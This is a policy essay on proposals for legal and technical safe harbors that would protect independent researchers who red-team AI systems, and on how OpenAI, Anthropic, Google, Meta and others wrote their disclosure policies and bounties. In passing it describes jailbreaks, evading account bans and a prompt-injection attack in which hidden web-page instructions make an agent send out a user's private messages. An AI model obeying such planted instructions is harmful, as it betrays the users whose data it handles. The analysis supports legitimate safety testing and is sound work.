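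Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest example. In some jurisdictions, knowingly asking a model for certain kinds of content can be a crime, even as a test, and the risk is greatest with systems that generate images or video. Outsiders therefore cannot safely run the most direct test of whether an image generator will produce such imagery. The 2025 brief for Stanford HAI explicitly covers only prohibited outputs "that would not otherwise violate the law". The authors asked governments to issue clear guidelines on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, to create their own safe harbors, which might require legislation.

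Private claimants are a smaller problem, but there are many of them. They could include copyright owners and people defamed by a chatbot's answer. Many products also combine systems from several companies. If a store builds its customer service chatbot on another company's model, the store can authorize tests of its own website but cannot waive the model developer's rights. A tester would need to check both companies' policies.

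The authors wrote the model text for US law. Its general promise has no geographical limit, so it should stop a company from suing a tester in Paris as well as one in Boston. But the authorization clause mentions only the CFAA and similar state laws. A tester in another country would have to find out whether the local law on computer misuse also depends on the owner's permission. Longpre and colleagues left this problem to future work. They added that AI companies might apply different policies to people depending on their location, in which case a tester could lose protection when traveling to another country.

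### Indemnity and a promise not to sue

The word "indemnify" in the letter implies much more protection than the model text offers. If the film studio sued the invented journalist, and the journalist spent $150,000 on lawyers and $50,000 to settle, a company that had indemnified the journalist would owe $200,000. Under the model text, the company would only have to state that the research was in good faith.

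The two promises also differ if the company itself breaks its promise and sues the journalist. The journalist could ask the court to dismiss the case because of the promise. But in the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, and the model text does not require the company to repay the journalist's costs.

Goldman repeated the letter's word in a press article, *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'*. A company lawyer who read only the letter could reasonably have thought the campaign wanted developers to pay strangers' legal bills. Few companies would agree to that, since they could not predict how many people would test their systems or who might sue the testers. A company gives up very little by promising not to sue researchers, unless it wants to sue them.

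The letter had been public for months when Longpre and colleagues dropped the word from their abstract for the ICML version. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that June that some companies supported the idea but many legal teams were averse to risk. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government made them.

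### Whether misusers could claim the protection

One objection is that people who misuse AI systems would call themselves researchers. For example, someone caught generating scam messages might claim to have been testing the company's safeguards.

Longpre and colleagues replied that calling a scam research would not protect the scammer, who would have to show that the project complied with the law and the disclosure policy. That includes showing that they reported their findings promptly and kept the details confidential for a period. Anyone who had sent the scam messages to real victims would fail immediately. The company would keep all its legal claims against people who broke the rules, and it would still have to protect its users from them.

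This is a good answer for lawsuits. The threat of a contract claim probably does little to deter serious criminals, who are hard to identify and already risk prosecution for fraud, so a company that gives up that threat loses little protection against crime. The threat has much more effect on a university researcher with a public name and an employer.

The supporting arguments are less convincing. When Facebook objected that it could not distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses of research tools, the Knight Institute answered that other laws already make this distinction. It cited US health privacy law, which allows research on sensitive medical records, sometimes without the patients' consent. But research without consent usually needs a review board's approval beforehand, so the example supports advance review better than judging conduct afterwards.

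In the October talk, Longpre described the researcher's commitments as "verifiable", but only some of them are. A company can check when a report arrived and which of its systems the tester used. It cannot check whether the tester deleted all copies of someone's data or gave a working jailbreak to a friend before reporting it. A dishonest tester could appear compliant by reporting on time, and the company might never discover the violation. The safe harbors that companies offer for security research have the same weakness.

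Klyman and colleagues went too far when they wrote that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", reasoning that foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. A researcher can obey every rule, wait 90 days and then publish a jailbreak that still works. In ordinary software, the delay usually gives the company time to release a fix. A developer may not be able to remove a weakness from a model as cleanly, and the same prompt may work on other companies' models. Publication could then help people who would not have found the flaw themselves. It might still do more good than harm, since it warns users and puts pressure on developers, but that depends on the flaw and how much detail the researcher publishes.

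The authors believed that the benefits of wider testing would outweigh the risk of misuse, but they acknowledged that others might disagree and called for more evidence. They also expected that the definition of good faith might need to change as AI models created new risks. A company has time to apply such a definition before it sues, because it can investigate for months, but an automated system may suspend an account within seconds.

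## The technical safe harbor the authors proposed

A company can stop a researcher without going to court by closing the researcher's account or limiting how many requests the account can send. A promise not to sue would not prevent this, so Longpre and colleagues also proposed a technical safe harbor, a second promise that would protect researchers' accounts.

Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper, and gave no refunds. The cost of such suspensions soon reaches hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. If a researcher uses one account for several projects, a suspension cuts off access for all of them.

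Suspensions also deter researchers who work openly more than they deter people who want to misuse a model, who have little to lose by trying again under another name. As a result, researchers may avoid studying flaws that attackers already exploit.

### The four commitments

The model text starts with a promise to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. As with the legal safe harbor, the researcher must follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy. The company then makes four specific commitments:

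- It will not limit research on the grounds that the research may be against its interests.
- It will run a researcher access program with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals.
- It will offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse.
- It will reinstate an account if it turns out to have penalized good-faith research.

"All reasonable efforts" is a weaker commitment than the legal text's "we will not," but it is realistic because any automated system that looks for misuse will sometimes flag a researcher. How well the safe harbor protects researchers therefore depends a lot on how quickly and fairly the company corrects these mistakes.

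The first commitment would be hard to enforce by itself. A company that dislikes a study can nearly always give another reason for stopping it, because the tests do break its usage policy. Only a reviewer with access to the company's records could tell whether that was the real reason. The last commitment restores the account but does not mention refunds, lost time or access to saved conversations that the researcher may need as evidence.

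The four commitments also leave rate limits unclear. In their summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the authors listed rate limits among the obstacles a technical safe harbor should address. A low enough limit could prevent a study of 10,000 prompts even if the account stayed open, and the company could still say it had penalized nobody.

The technical safe harbor does not require a company to switch off its safeguards. The model can keep refusing requests while researchers try to get past the refusals.

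### Review before the research

Longpre and colleagues described two ways to keep these promises. In the first, the company lets trusted outside organizations, such as universities, nonprofits or government bodies, decide which researchers get access. Each organization receives API keys (codes that identify the sender of a request) and gives them to researchers it has approved. If someone misuses a key, the company can trace it to the organization, which is held responsible.

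This would save the company work and leave the decision to people with no product to protect. The idea had precedents. In 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed an independent board to review access requests, and in 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed a special API for researchers.

The authors suggested a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that gives researchers computing power, data and models donated by companies and federal agencies. The program had opened in January 2024, and AI developers were already contributing. The National Science Foundation, which leads it, lists up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. Longpre and colleagues wanted NAIRR to help choose the approved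 organizations, which would include foreign universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI.

As evidence that the approach could work, they cited the University of Michigan's role as a "trusted intermediary" for research on Meta's data. The study, on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, is a poor example. Michigan's part was to archive and release the data, according to ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023). Two academics from other universities led the outside team and chose its other members.

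Meta paid for the study, and the outside academics never held the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project for three years, judged the research trustworthy but called it "independence by permission". He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the project was not a model for future work.

A better example is Meta's Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts that Meta opened to outside researchers in November 2023. Researchers had to apply through ICPSR, a data archive at the University of Michigan, according to the Institute for Social Research's *ICPSR to facilitate researcher access to Meta’s API Products* (2023). This was close to what Longpre and colleagues had in mind, although it is harder to decide who may try to extract weapons instructions from a chatbot than who may read public posts.

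That December, Meta (2025) announced that a French data center, CASD, would replace Michigan in reviewing applications, and that researchers would apply through a portal run by Meta. Michigan's Social Media Archive, SOMAR, still lets approved researchers analyze the data in its secure environment, but since March 2026 it has charged new users $1,000 to set up and $371 a month, while Meta's own environment is free. Michigan's role showed that an outside body can vet researchers for a large company, but also that the company can replace that body when it likes. The university was also not financially independent of Meta, which had given $1.3 million to help build the archive, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M pairs with Meta to build social media data archive*.

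### Review after a suspension

The second design is for companies that do not want to share decisions about access. The company still enforces its own rules, but a researcher whose account it suspends can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. NAIRR's partner organizations might supply the reviewers. The company publishes its criteria and the outcomes so outsiders can see whether it treats critics fairly and pressure it if it does not.

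An appeals process is easier to start, because nobody has to review researchers whom the company never flags. But the research stops while the appeal is pending, and the reviewer has to rely on the company for records of what the account sent and why the company objected.

### The procedure step by step

In an appendix, Longpre and colleagues sketched a procedure that combines an appeal with registration in advance. It has six steps:

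1. The researcher registers the project with the company. The form includes the API key, the investigators, their institution with proof of affiliation, the schedule, and any sensitive topics that would break the usage policy.
2. The researcher reports flaws through the same platform, so that the company can link each report to the project.
3. If the company's systems flag an account, the company looks for a matching form. If it finds none, it can suspend the account.
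4. If it finds one, it checks three criteria. The researcher must belong to a recognized academic or research institution, the violations must fit the registered topics and schedule, and there must be no evidence that the researcher broke the disclosure policy.
5. If the account meets all three criteria but the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account. It then contacts the institution or the supervisor and explains why.
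6. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, under published criteria and within a fixed time, such as 30 days. If necessary, the company can ask the head of the department whether the institution stands by the work.

The fifth step weakens the protection considerably, because a researcher who has done everything right can still lose their account before being told why. The procedure mainly offers a good chance of getting the account back.

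### A graduate student's case

Suppose a graduate student at a university on the approved list wants to know whether a chatbot handles requests for self-harm advice as safely in Hmong as in English. The student registers the topic, the API key, a supervisor's name and a six-week schedule that begins on 8 April. On the third day of testing, an automated system flags the account.

The company searches for the key and finds the form. The university is a recognized institution, the prompts match the topic and dates, and the student has published nothing yet, so the account should stay open. Without the form, the company would have seen only a stranger repeatedly asking about self-harm in a language few of its staff could read.

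The company might still worry that the student is in danger. It suspends the account and writes to the supervisor, who confirms that the project is genuine. If the company is not satisfied and the student appeals on 12 April, the decision could come as late as 12 May. Even if the student won, only a week of the schedule would then remain to finish the tests.

An honest researcher could also fail the second criterion, because red teaming often leads to tests the researcher didn't plan. If the chatbot named a drug, the student might test whether it would also explain how to buy it, which the registration form doesn't cover. The procedure has no step for amending a registration, although a company could easily add one.

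### An unaffiliated artist's case

Suppose an unaffiliated artist tests whether an image generator copies scenes from films. The artist can register a name, a key, a topic and a schedule, but has no institutional email address or supervisor. When the company flags the account and checks the form, the artist fails the first criterion. The company can then suspend the account, even if the artist has carefully followed the disclosure rules.

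An appeal might not help a researcher without an affiliation, because a reviewer who applied the same criteria would reach the same result, and no head of department could vouch for the work. The authors' procedure would probably not have helped their co-author Southen, who listed no affiliation.

Under the first design, the approved organizations choose their own researchers, so a nonprofit could give the artist one of its keys. But the nonprofit would be responsible for anything the artist did with the key, which gives it a reason to turn away people it does not know.

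The rules for some existing data archives suggest how demanding such organizations can be. SOMAR rejects personal email addresses and doesn't accept a personal website as proof of affiliation. For data available only in its secure environment, the lead researcher needs a terminal degree, such as a PhD, and a legal representative of the institution must sign an agreement. Under those rules, even the graduate student could not lead the project. But SOMAR has to protect sensitive information about real people, so a program for testing chatbots could reasonably require less.

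### Telling researchers from attackers

The authors acknowledged that the main difficulty was distinguishing researchers from people with bad intentions, since both may send the same prompts. They proposed looking at who sent the prompts and whether an institution would vouch for that person. They expected that contacting the institution would "likely rule out the vast majority of malicious actors", but gave no evidence.

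It would probably stop a casual impostor, but it would do less against someone who had stolen a registered key or a real scientist with bad intentions. The problem is hardest in fields such as biology, where dangerous and useful work can look alike. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that systems for detecting weapons development can also flag legitimate research.

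An impostor who gets an exemption for hate speech tests gains more attempts at producing hate speech, which is a small danger, but more attempts at extracting a recipe for a pathogen could be a serious one. A company could reasonably require stricter review for pathogen tests, but the procedure in the appendix is the same for both.

### Cost and confidentiality

Independent review of every suspension would be expensive. According to Anthropic figures relayed by the campaign site No AI Lockout, the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals (more than 280 a day), and granted about 1,700 of them. The figures do not show how many of these users were researchers, but probably few were. Registration would let a company identify researchers' appeals and send only those to an independent reviewer.

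Confidentiality is a problem for both sides. Companies want to protect trade secrets and sensitive data, and Longpre and colleagues conceded that disclosure rules become harder to enforce as more people get access. An independent reviewer might also need to know how a company detects misuse, which the company would not want attackers to learn.

Researchers would have to tell the company in advance what they planned to test, when, and with which key. The company could then fix the weakness before the test or give that key more careful answers, in which case the results would be poor evidence of what ordinary users see. Journalists would have particular reason not to take part. A university or nonprofit could hold the forms instead and disclose one only when the company flags the account concerned. The authors did not propose this, and their version gives the forms to the company.

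### Who counts as a researcher

The procedure in the appendix protects only people backed by a recognized institution, while the legal safe harbor protects anyone who follows the rules. The authors recognized part of this problem, warning that delegated access would have "severe limitations" if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics, so they wanted NAIRR to help choose the partners.

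The difference has a practical reason. A company that sees a possible attack has to act at once, and it can check an affiliation quickly. But this justifies the requirement only for the first decision. An appeal reviewer has time to read the prompts and the researcher's reports, and could judge the artist by the same standard as the student.

The four commitments would allow this, because they apply to good-faith research and do not mention affiliation. The restriction comes from the appendix, which the authors presented as a sketch. A company could keep most of the procedure and accept other evidence from people without an institution, such as a record of responsible reports.

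### What became of the proposal

No developer appears to have adopted the full procedure. Several companies run researcher access programs, but programs in which the company selects the applicants lack the independent review the authors wanted.

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the program is now becoming permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). In September 2026 the NSF announced an operations center to run it. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with a partner in Texas and receive $35 million over five years. The center will coordinate the organizations that donate resources, build a national portal, and train and support users. Its published tasks do not include the role the authors had suggested for NAIRR, which was to vouch for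 people who test AI systems and hear their appeals.

The program has some of what the proposal needs. The pilot reviewed proposals every month and had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. But it accepted only US-based applicants from US institutions, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, so the artist and any foreign university would have been ineligible. Developers mostly contributed credits, computing time and technical help. None of the contributions the NSF lists includes a promise to leave a researcher's account open.

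## OpenAI's response

Longpre and colleagues credited only OpenAI with changing its terms because of their proposal. OpenAI made the change in late January 2024, more than a month before the letter came out. Between those dates, its lawyers told a court that *The New York Times* had paid someone to "hack" ChatGPT.

### An unanswered email and an early draft

OpenAI opened its bug bounty on Bugcrowd in April 2023, and the terms already included a safe harbor. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the company would deny this protection to anyone who used extortion or threats. Testers had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team authorized its release.

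Safety research had no such protection. OpenAI wrote in its publication policy that outsiders should be able to evaluate its products for "safety or bias problems", but its usage policy forbade many of the prompts that such work requires. Longpre and colleagues emailed the company to ask whether the usage policy had exemptions for research, and nobody replied. They do not date the email, so they may have sent it before or after OpenAI saw their draft.

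The draft had more effect. After reading it, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", as quoted in the authors' post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The only evidence that the draft caused the change is the authors' statement. They had an interest in showing that the proposal worked, but the timing fits, and OpenAI does not appear to have disputed their account. Any researcher could have sent the email, but far fewer could have got a draft paper read by people able to change the policy.

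### What the new wording covered

By July 2024, OpenAI's terms on Bugcrowd contained a section on "model issues". OpenAI placed warnings in capitals above and below the section, telling testers not to skim. The section listed jailbreaks, hallucinations, and getting the model "to say bad things to you" or write malicious code. OpenAI would not pay for reports of these issues or accept them through Bugcrowd, and it asked testers to use a separate form instead. It said that such problems are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly and that they often need substantial research.

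The key commitment comes at the end of the section, where OpenAI says it "will provide Safe Harbor protection, as outlined below, for model issues research". The research must follow the policy. On a natural reading, the commitment covers every kind of test on the list, so it extends well beyond security. It doesn't require a degree or an employer, so an artist could rely on it as much as a professor could.

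The word "academic" appears only in the next sentence, which says OpenAI "may reward academic research related to model safety" in "some very limited cases". OpenAI invites people to submit research papers but does not define "academic", and the request for papers is the only clue to its meaning. The 2025 brief for Stanford HAI describes the safe harbor itself as covering academic safety research in limited cases, but in the July 2024 text that limit applies to rewards. Perhaps OpenAI had reworded the January version by then, or perhaps the brief combines the two sentences into one promise. The difference matters to people like Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper, who would gain nothing from a safe harbor limited to academics.

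OpenAI came close to adopting the proposed solution to the conflict with its usage policy. Its rules authorize any testing that complies with the disclosure policy. They also require testers to follow "any other relevant agreements", but the disclosure policy prevails if the two are inconsistent. A tester who asked ChatGPT for hate speech could therefore argue that OpenAI had permitted the request, even though the usage policy forbade it. The draft safe harbor waived the conflicting terms outright, which would leave less room for dispute.

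OpenAI also had a better way of judging good faith than Meta and Anthropic, which reserved the decision for themselves. OpenAI listed rules that separate "good-faith hacking" from malicious attacks, and kept sole discretion only over the priority and size of rewards. In a dispute, a researcher could show that they had followed the rules.

However, neither the rules nor the section on model issues mentions account suspension. A researcher could try the same argument about which document prevails, but only after an automated system had closed the account.

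### Why the scope remained unclear

Longpre and colleagues wrote that "some ambiguity remains as to the scope of protected activities", but did not say what the ambiguity was. They may have meant any of several ambiguities in the July 2024 text.

The most obvious ambiguity is in the word "scope". Under OpenAI's rules, researchers may test only systems that are in scope, but the content of prompts and responses is described as "strictly out of scope" in the section on model issues. The company almost certainly meant that it would not pay for reports about such content, because otherwise its promise of a safe harbor for model research would protect nothing. But a university lawyer might want clearer wording before approving a project.

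Publication is a more serious problem. The proposed safe harbor generally lets a researcher publish once an agreed period has passed. Under OpenAI's rules, the researcher must wait for permission from the security team, which "aims" to give it within 90 days. If it doesn't, the researcher must either keep waiting or break a rule on which OpenAI's safe harbor depends. It is also unclear whether the rule applies to jailbreaks, since it concerns "vulnerability details" and OpenAI says that model issues are not ordinary bugs. If it does apply, the company could hold back an embarrassing paper by not answering.

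OpenAI's privacy rule is also stricter than the paper's version because it bans even unintentional access to other people's data. That makes testing models for memorized private information riskier still.

These are defects of drafting, and OpenAI could have fixed most of them with a few sentences.

### The accusation against *The New York Times*

The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their products. To support the claim, it attached as Exhibit J more than 100 pages of ChatGPT outputs that closely matched its articles.

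On 26 February 2024, OpenAI (2024) asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss parts of the case. In the filing's opening paragraphs, which the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduced in *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said this person needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the "highly anomalous results" in Exhibit J, and succeeded only by exploiting a bug that the company had promised to address. It also complained of "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use" (quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI says New York Times 'hacked' ChatGPT to build copyright lawsuit*, 2024).

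Although OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT, it did not name the supposed hacker or accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024).

Ian Crosby, the newspaper's lead lawyer, told Gizmodo that what OpenAI called hacking was "simply using OpenAI's products" to look for evidence of copying. In its reply to the court on 11 March, the newspaper said that GPT-4 would recite memorized articles when given only their first few words or sentences, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). It called the hacking accusation "as irrelevant as it is false", as quoted in Law360's *NY Times Says OpenAI Is 'Grandstanding' In Dismissal Bid* (2024).

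If the newspaper's description is right, its method was very different from hacking. Typing the start of an article and seeing how a language model continues it is a standard way to check whether the model has memorized the text. But the two accounts could both be true. A short prompt might work for some articles and fail for many others, so a tester who tried enough of them would get thousands of failures even with a simple method.

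Judge Sidney Stein ruled on the motion on 4 April 2025. He dismissed some of the newspaper's claims, including one that OpenAI had removed copyright information from its articles, but let others proceed. One of those was contributory infringement, which holds a company responsible for copying by its users. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that Stein pointed to the examples in Exhibit J, which OpenAI had blamed on a hacker, when he allowed that claim. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so he did not need to decide how the newspaper had obtained the examples.

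The newspaper later dropped the contributory claim for an unrelated reason. A Supreme Court decision in a music copyright case, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, had ruled out its legal theory, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The rest of the case continued. In November 2026, both sides were waiting for a decision on whether Stein could resolve the main issues without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

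OpenAI still argues that such outputs are rare. In a brief of 23 October 2026, it said that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. The figure helps explain the company's original complaint, because a red teamer can prove that a system is capable of something without showing that it happens often. Frequency matters a great deal for a newspaper's losses, but less for instructions on building a weapon, where one success may be enough. Outside testers usually cannot measure frequency, because only the developer has everyone's chats.

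### What the case meant for researchers

Longpre and colleagues cited the accusation to show that the legal risks were "not theoretical". They wrote that OpenAI had tried to get the lawsuit dismissed by arguing that the newspaper's research was hacking. This overstates the role of the accusation. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss only parts of the case, and the ruling depended on matters such as time limits and the reach of copyright law.

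The complaint about "deceptive prompts" should worry researchers more than the word "hack". Nearly every jailbreak deceives the model in some way, and most break the usage policy. A company that objects to a newspaper doing this could also object to a graduate student doing it. OpenAI made the argument about a month after promising a safe harbor for research on model issues.

The two positions can be reconciled, because neither OpenAI's safe harbor nor the proposed one would have clearly protected the newspaper. The newspaper collected the outputs as evidence for a lawsuit, while the proposal required good-faith research to serve mainly to improve security or safety. Exhibit J is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat someone who reported a flaw through the proper form and waited for permission to publish.

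### The disclosure policy since 2025

In February 2025, the authors' brief for Stanford HAI still quoted OpenAI's promise on model issues. OpenAI's position since then is less certain. It updated its main disclosure policy on 20 November 2025, according to a copy of the *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*. In June 2026, the policy on OpenAI's own site was only a few paragraphs long. It welcomed "hackers acting in good faith" but contained no safe harbor and did not mention research on model behavior. It referred researchers to the bug bounty page for detailed rules.

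The 2024 promise may still be on that page, since OpenAI had put it there, but a researcher who read only the main policy would not learn that it had existed. On a help page from the same month, OpenAI said the policy explained how to request authorization and which kinds of testing are in scope, but the short version explains neither.

In November 2025, OpenAI also published a policy on when it would assign entries in the CVE list, a public catalog of software vulnerabilities. The policy excluded jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behavior, which OpenAI (2025) encouraged people to report through "dedicated channels". Someone who finds a security flaw in software that OpenAI distributes may get a numbered public record with their name on it, but the policy offers no equivalent for a safety flaw.

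### The safety bounty of 2026

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty program for safety flaws. OpenAI (2026) described the program as mainly about agents, which are AI systems that browse websites or use other software on a person's behalf. One flaw it covers is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, perhaps by sending out the user's private messages. To qualify, such an attack must work at least half the time.

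OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a report of a serious, consistently reproducible flaw that includes a suggested fix, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI decides the amount. The program follows the rules of the older security bounty with some additions, so any safe harbor still in those rules should apply to it too.

The public program was a change from 2024, when OpenAI said that safety issues did not fit well within a bounty program, but the company kept much of its earlier reasoning. Ordinary jailbreaks are still out of scope. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It also runs occasional private contests on subjects such as biological risks, which researchers must apply to join. A study showing that ChatGPT gives worse answers about self-harm in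 Hmong than in English would have trouble qualifying, because retraining a model to handle a language better is not a discrete fix.

The program also covers ways of evading account suspensions and bans, so OpenAI will consider paying researchers who find them. However, OpenAI does not promise in its announcement to leave those researchers' own accounts open.

### Programs that require an application

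OpenAI also has programs for researchers it selects. Its Researcher Access Program offered subsidized credits for its models, and Longpre and colleagues based their own registration form partly on the program's application form. The company also accepts proposals for cybersecurity research through a grant program.

The red teaming network gives OpenAI more control. CyberScoop reported in early 2026 that the company vets the members, commissions the work and decides which members to use. Some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. The network can bring in expertise that OpenAI lacks, but it is not independent evaluation, because OpenAI chooses both the testers and the assignments. Outsiders who want to test something OpenAI has not thought of, or would rather not examine, still have to use an ordinary account.

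## Responses from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection

OpenAI changed its terms before the letter was published, but Longpre and colleagues did not credit any of the other six developers they reviewed with a similar change. A press report on the letter, *Top AI researchers ask OpenAI, Meta and more to allow independent research*, included no reply from Anthropic, Google, Meta or Midjourney, and did not mention Cohere or Inflection. A company can answer privately or change a policy without explaining why, so the lack of a published reply does not show that it refused, and its policies are better evidence of its response.

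By the end of 2023, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection had all publicly praised outside testing. Anthropic and Google also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that aimed to "enable independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety". But the companies mostly meant testing by people they had hired or invited, or testing for flaws they had offered to pay for. The letter's signatories asked them to protect testers and tests they had not chosen.

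### Anthropic

Anthropic's disclosure policy of December 2023 limited its safe harbor to security research and disallowed "adversarial testing", so someone who tricked Claude into giving harmful advice had no protection. Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether researchers had acted in good faith, so even someone who found a security flaw in the login system had protection only if Anthropic approved of their conduct.

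In March 2023, Anthropic said it planned to "allow an independent, external organization to evaluate both our model's capabilities and safety". But it offered no bug bounty to uninvited researchers with ordinary accounts, and had no published way for them to appeal a suspension.

Anthropic's legal promise had hardly improved by 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models and policies. Its file on Anthropic, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, reproduces the newer wording. Anthropic promised not to take legal action over a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities if it decided, "in our sole determination", that the effort met its rules. Researchers could not attach conditions to their reports or make threats. Anthropic excluded model testing and content issues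 from both the disclosure policy and the safe harbor.

That exclusion affects more AI researchers than the discretion clause does. For example, one researcher might find a way to read other customers' chats, while another finds a prompt that makes Claude explain how to stalk someone. Even if both report promptly and tell nobody else, the safe harbor can protect only the first, and Anthropic decides whether it does. The newer wording at least makes the exclusion clear, so researchers can find out before they start that their project isn't covered.

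Another part of Anthropic's disclosure policy, quoted by CyberScoop in 2026, allows researchers to take only the steps "minimally required to reasonably prove that such potential vulnerability exists". This rule is sensible for ordinary software, where one demonstration proves that a page leaks data, but it would work badly for research on model behavior. Measuring how often Claude gives dangerous medical advice might take 2,000 prompts, but the rule could require researchers to stop at the first bad answer, because that answer would already prove that the problem exists.

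Anthropic also told researchers not to reveal a vulnerability without notice from the company. Elsewhere in the policy, it wrote that it would "fully support researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover" and wanted only to coordinate the timing. The two passages suggest that a researcher can eventually publish a security flaw. They offer little help to someone who finds a new jailbreak if the policy still excludes model testing, as it did in 2025. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

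Anthropic does pay for some of the research that its disclosure policy leaves out. It runs a bounty program with HackerOne for flaws in the safeguards against misuse of its models. By 2025 the program focused on models, including Claude Opus 4, that needed ASL-3, one of Anthropic's stricter levels of protection. Participants presumably have permission to attempt jailbreaks, since Anthropic pays for them. But Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic no credit for the bounty because its terms were not public.

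In early 2024 Anthropic had only a limited early access program for academic researchers. By 2025 it was offering free API credits for work on "AI safety and alignment topics that we consider high priority", with an application form and a review on the first Monday of each month. The fixed review date partly addresses the complaint that applicants to company programs waited indefinitely. But the company still chose the topics and the applicants, and a researcher studying copyright or political bias might not qualify. The credits also don't protect a researcher's account from suspension.

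### Google

In June 2023, Google promised to expand its bounty programs to "reward and incentivize research around AI safety and security". The 2024 review found that Google had a security bounty but no legal safe harbor.

A bounty offers some protection even without a written promise, because a company that publicly invites people to look for certain flaws would have trouble arguing in court that they had no permission to look. This protection covers only the flaws the bounty lists.

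Google settled much of that question in October 2025, when it opened a separate bounty for its AI products with rewards of up to $20,000 before bonuses. Google pays for reports of attacks that affect security, such as hidden text that makes an AI assistant unlock someone's door or send out their private data. It left jailbreaks and other content problems out of the program and asked people to report them through the feedback tools in its products.

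This division has some practical justification. A feedback tool can send the company the conversation itself, which helps engineers work out what went wrong, and a bounty team cannot fix a model's general tendency to give bad answers. But clicking a feedback button does not start a waiting period after which the finder may publish or give them permission to keep testing, both of which someone with a systematic study of harmful answers would need.

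Google changed its position on access for researchers. The 2024 review had found no program at Google that gave API credits to outside researchers. Wan and colleagues list Google as one of five companies that disclosed such a program in 2025, along with Anthropic, IBM, Meta and the business software company Writer. It is unclear whether the letter contributed to the change, because Google had promised to encourage safety research before the campaign began.

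### Meta

Meta told the UK government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 that "both internal and external red teaming" were improving its work. Its safe harbor for outside researchers was unusual in covering privacy and security problems in the Llama 2 model itself, including "being able to leak or extract training data". Most security policies discourage this kind of test because a researcher who makes a model repeat its training data may come across someone's personal information. On this subject, Meta's list of permitted tests was more useful than the campaign's own template, which forbade researchers from intentionally seeking other people's data.

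Meta's protection could cover a researcher who extracted phone numbers from Llama 2, but not one who elicited other kinds of harmful output, such as praise for a massacre. Like Anthropic, Meta kept the discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

A researcher testing Llama 2 needed less protection than one testing Claude or Gemini, because anyone could download Llama 2 and test it privately. Longpre and colleagues pointed out, however, that Meta could revoke the right to use the model. Meta could not disable a downloaded copy, but a university that kept using one without a license would risk a copyright claim.

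The Llama 2 license also ends for anyone who starts a lawsuit or similar proceeding claiming that Llama 2 or its outputs infringe their own rights. Two accounts described this clause too broadly. Longpre and colleagues wrote that Meta would end access if someone used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation, and the press report on the letter said that a user would lose the license merely by alleging infringement.

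Suppose a novelist downloads Llama 2 and finds that it can reproduce three chapters of her book. She can publish this without triggering the clause. If she sues Meta over it, she loses her license, and the right to run more tests for her case, on the day she files. A computer scientist with no copyright at stake could publish the same result and keep testing. The clause therefore puts pressure on copyright owners, who have the strongest reason to test for copying, but has little effect on most safety research.

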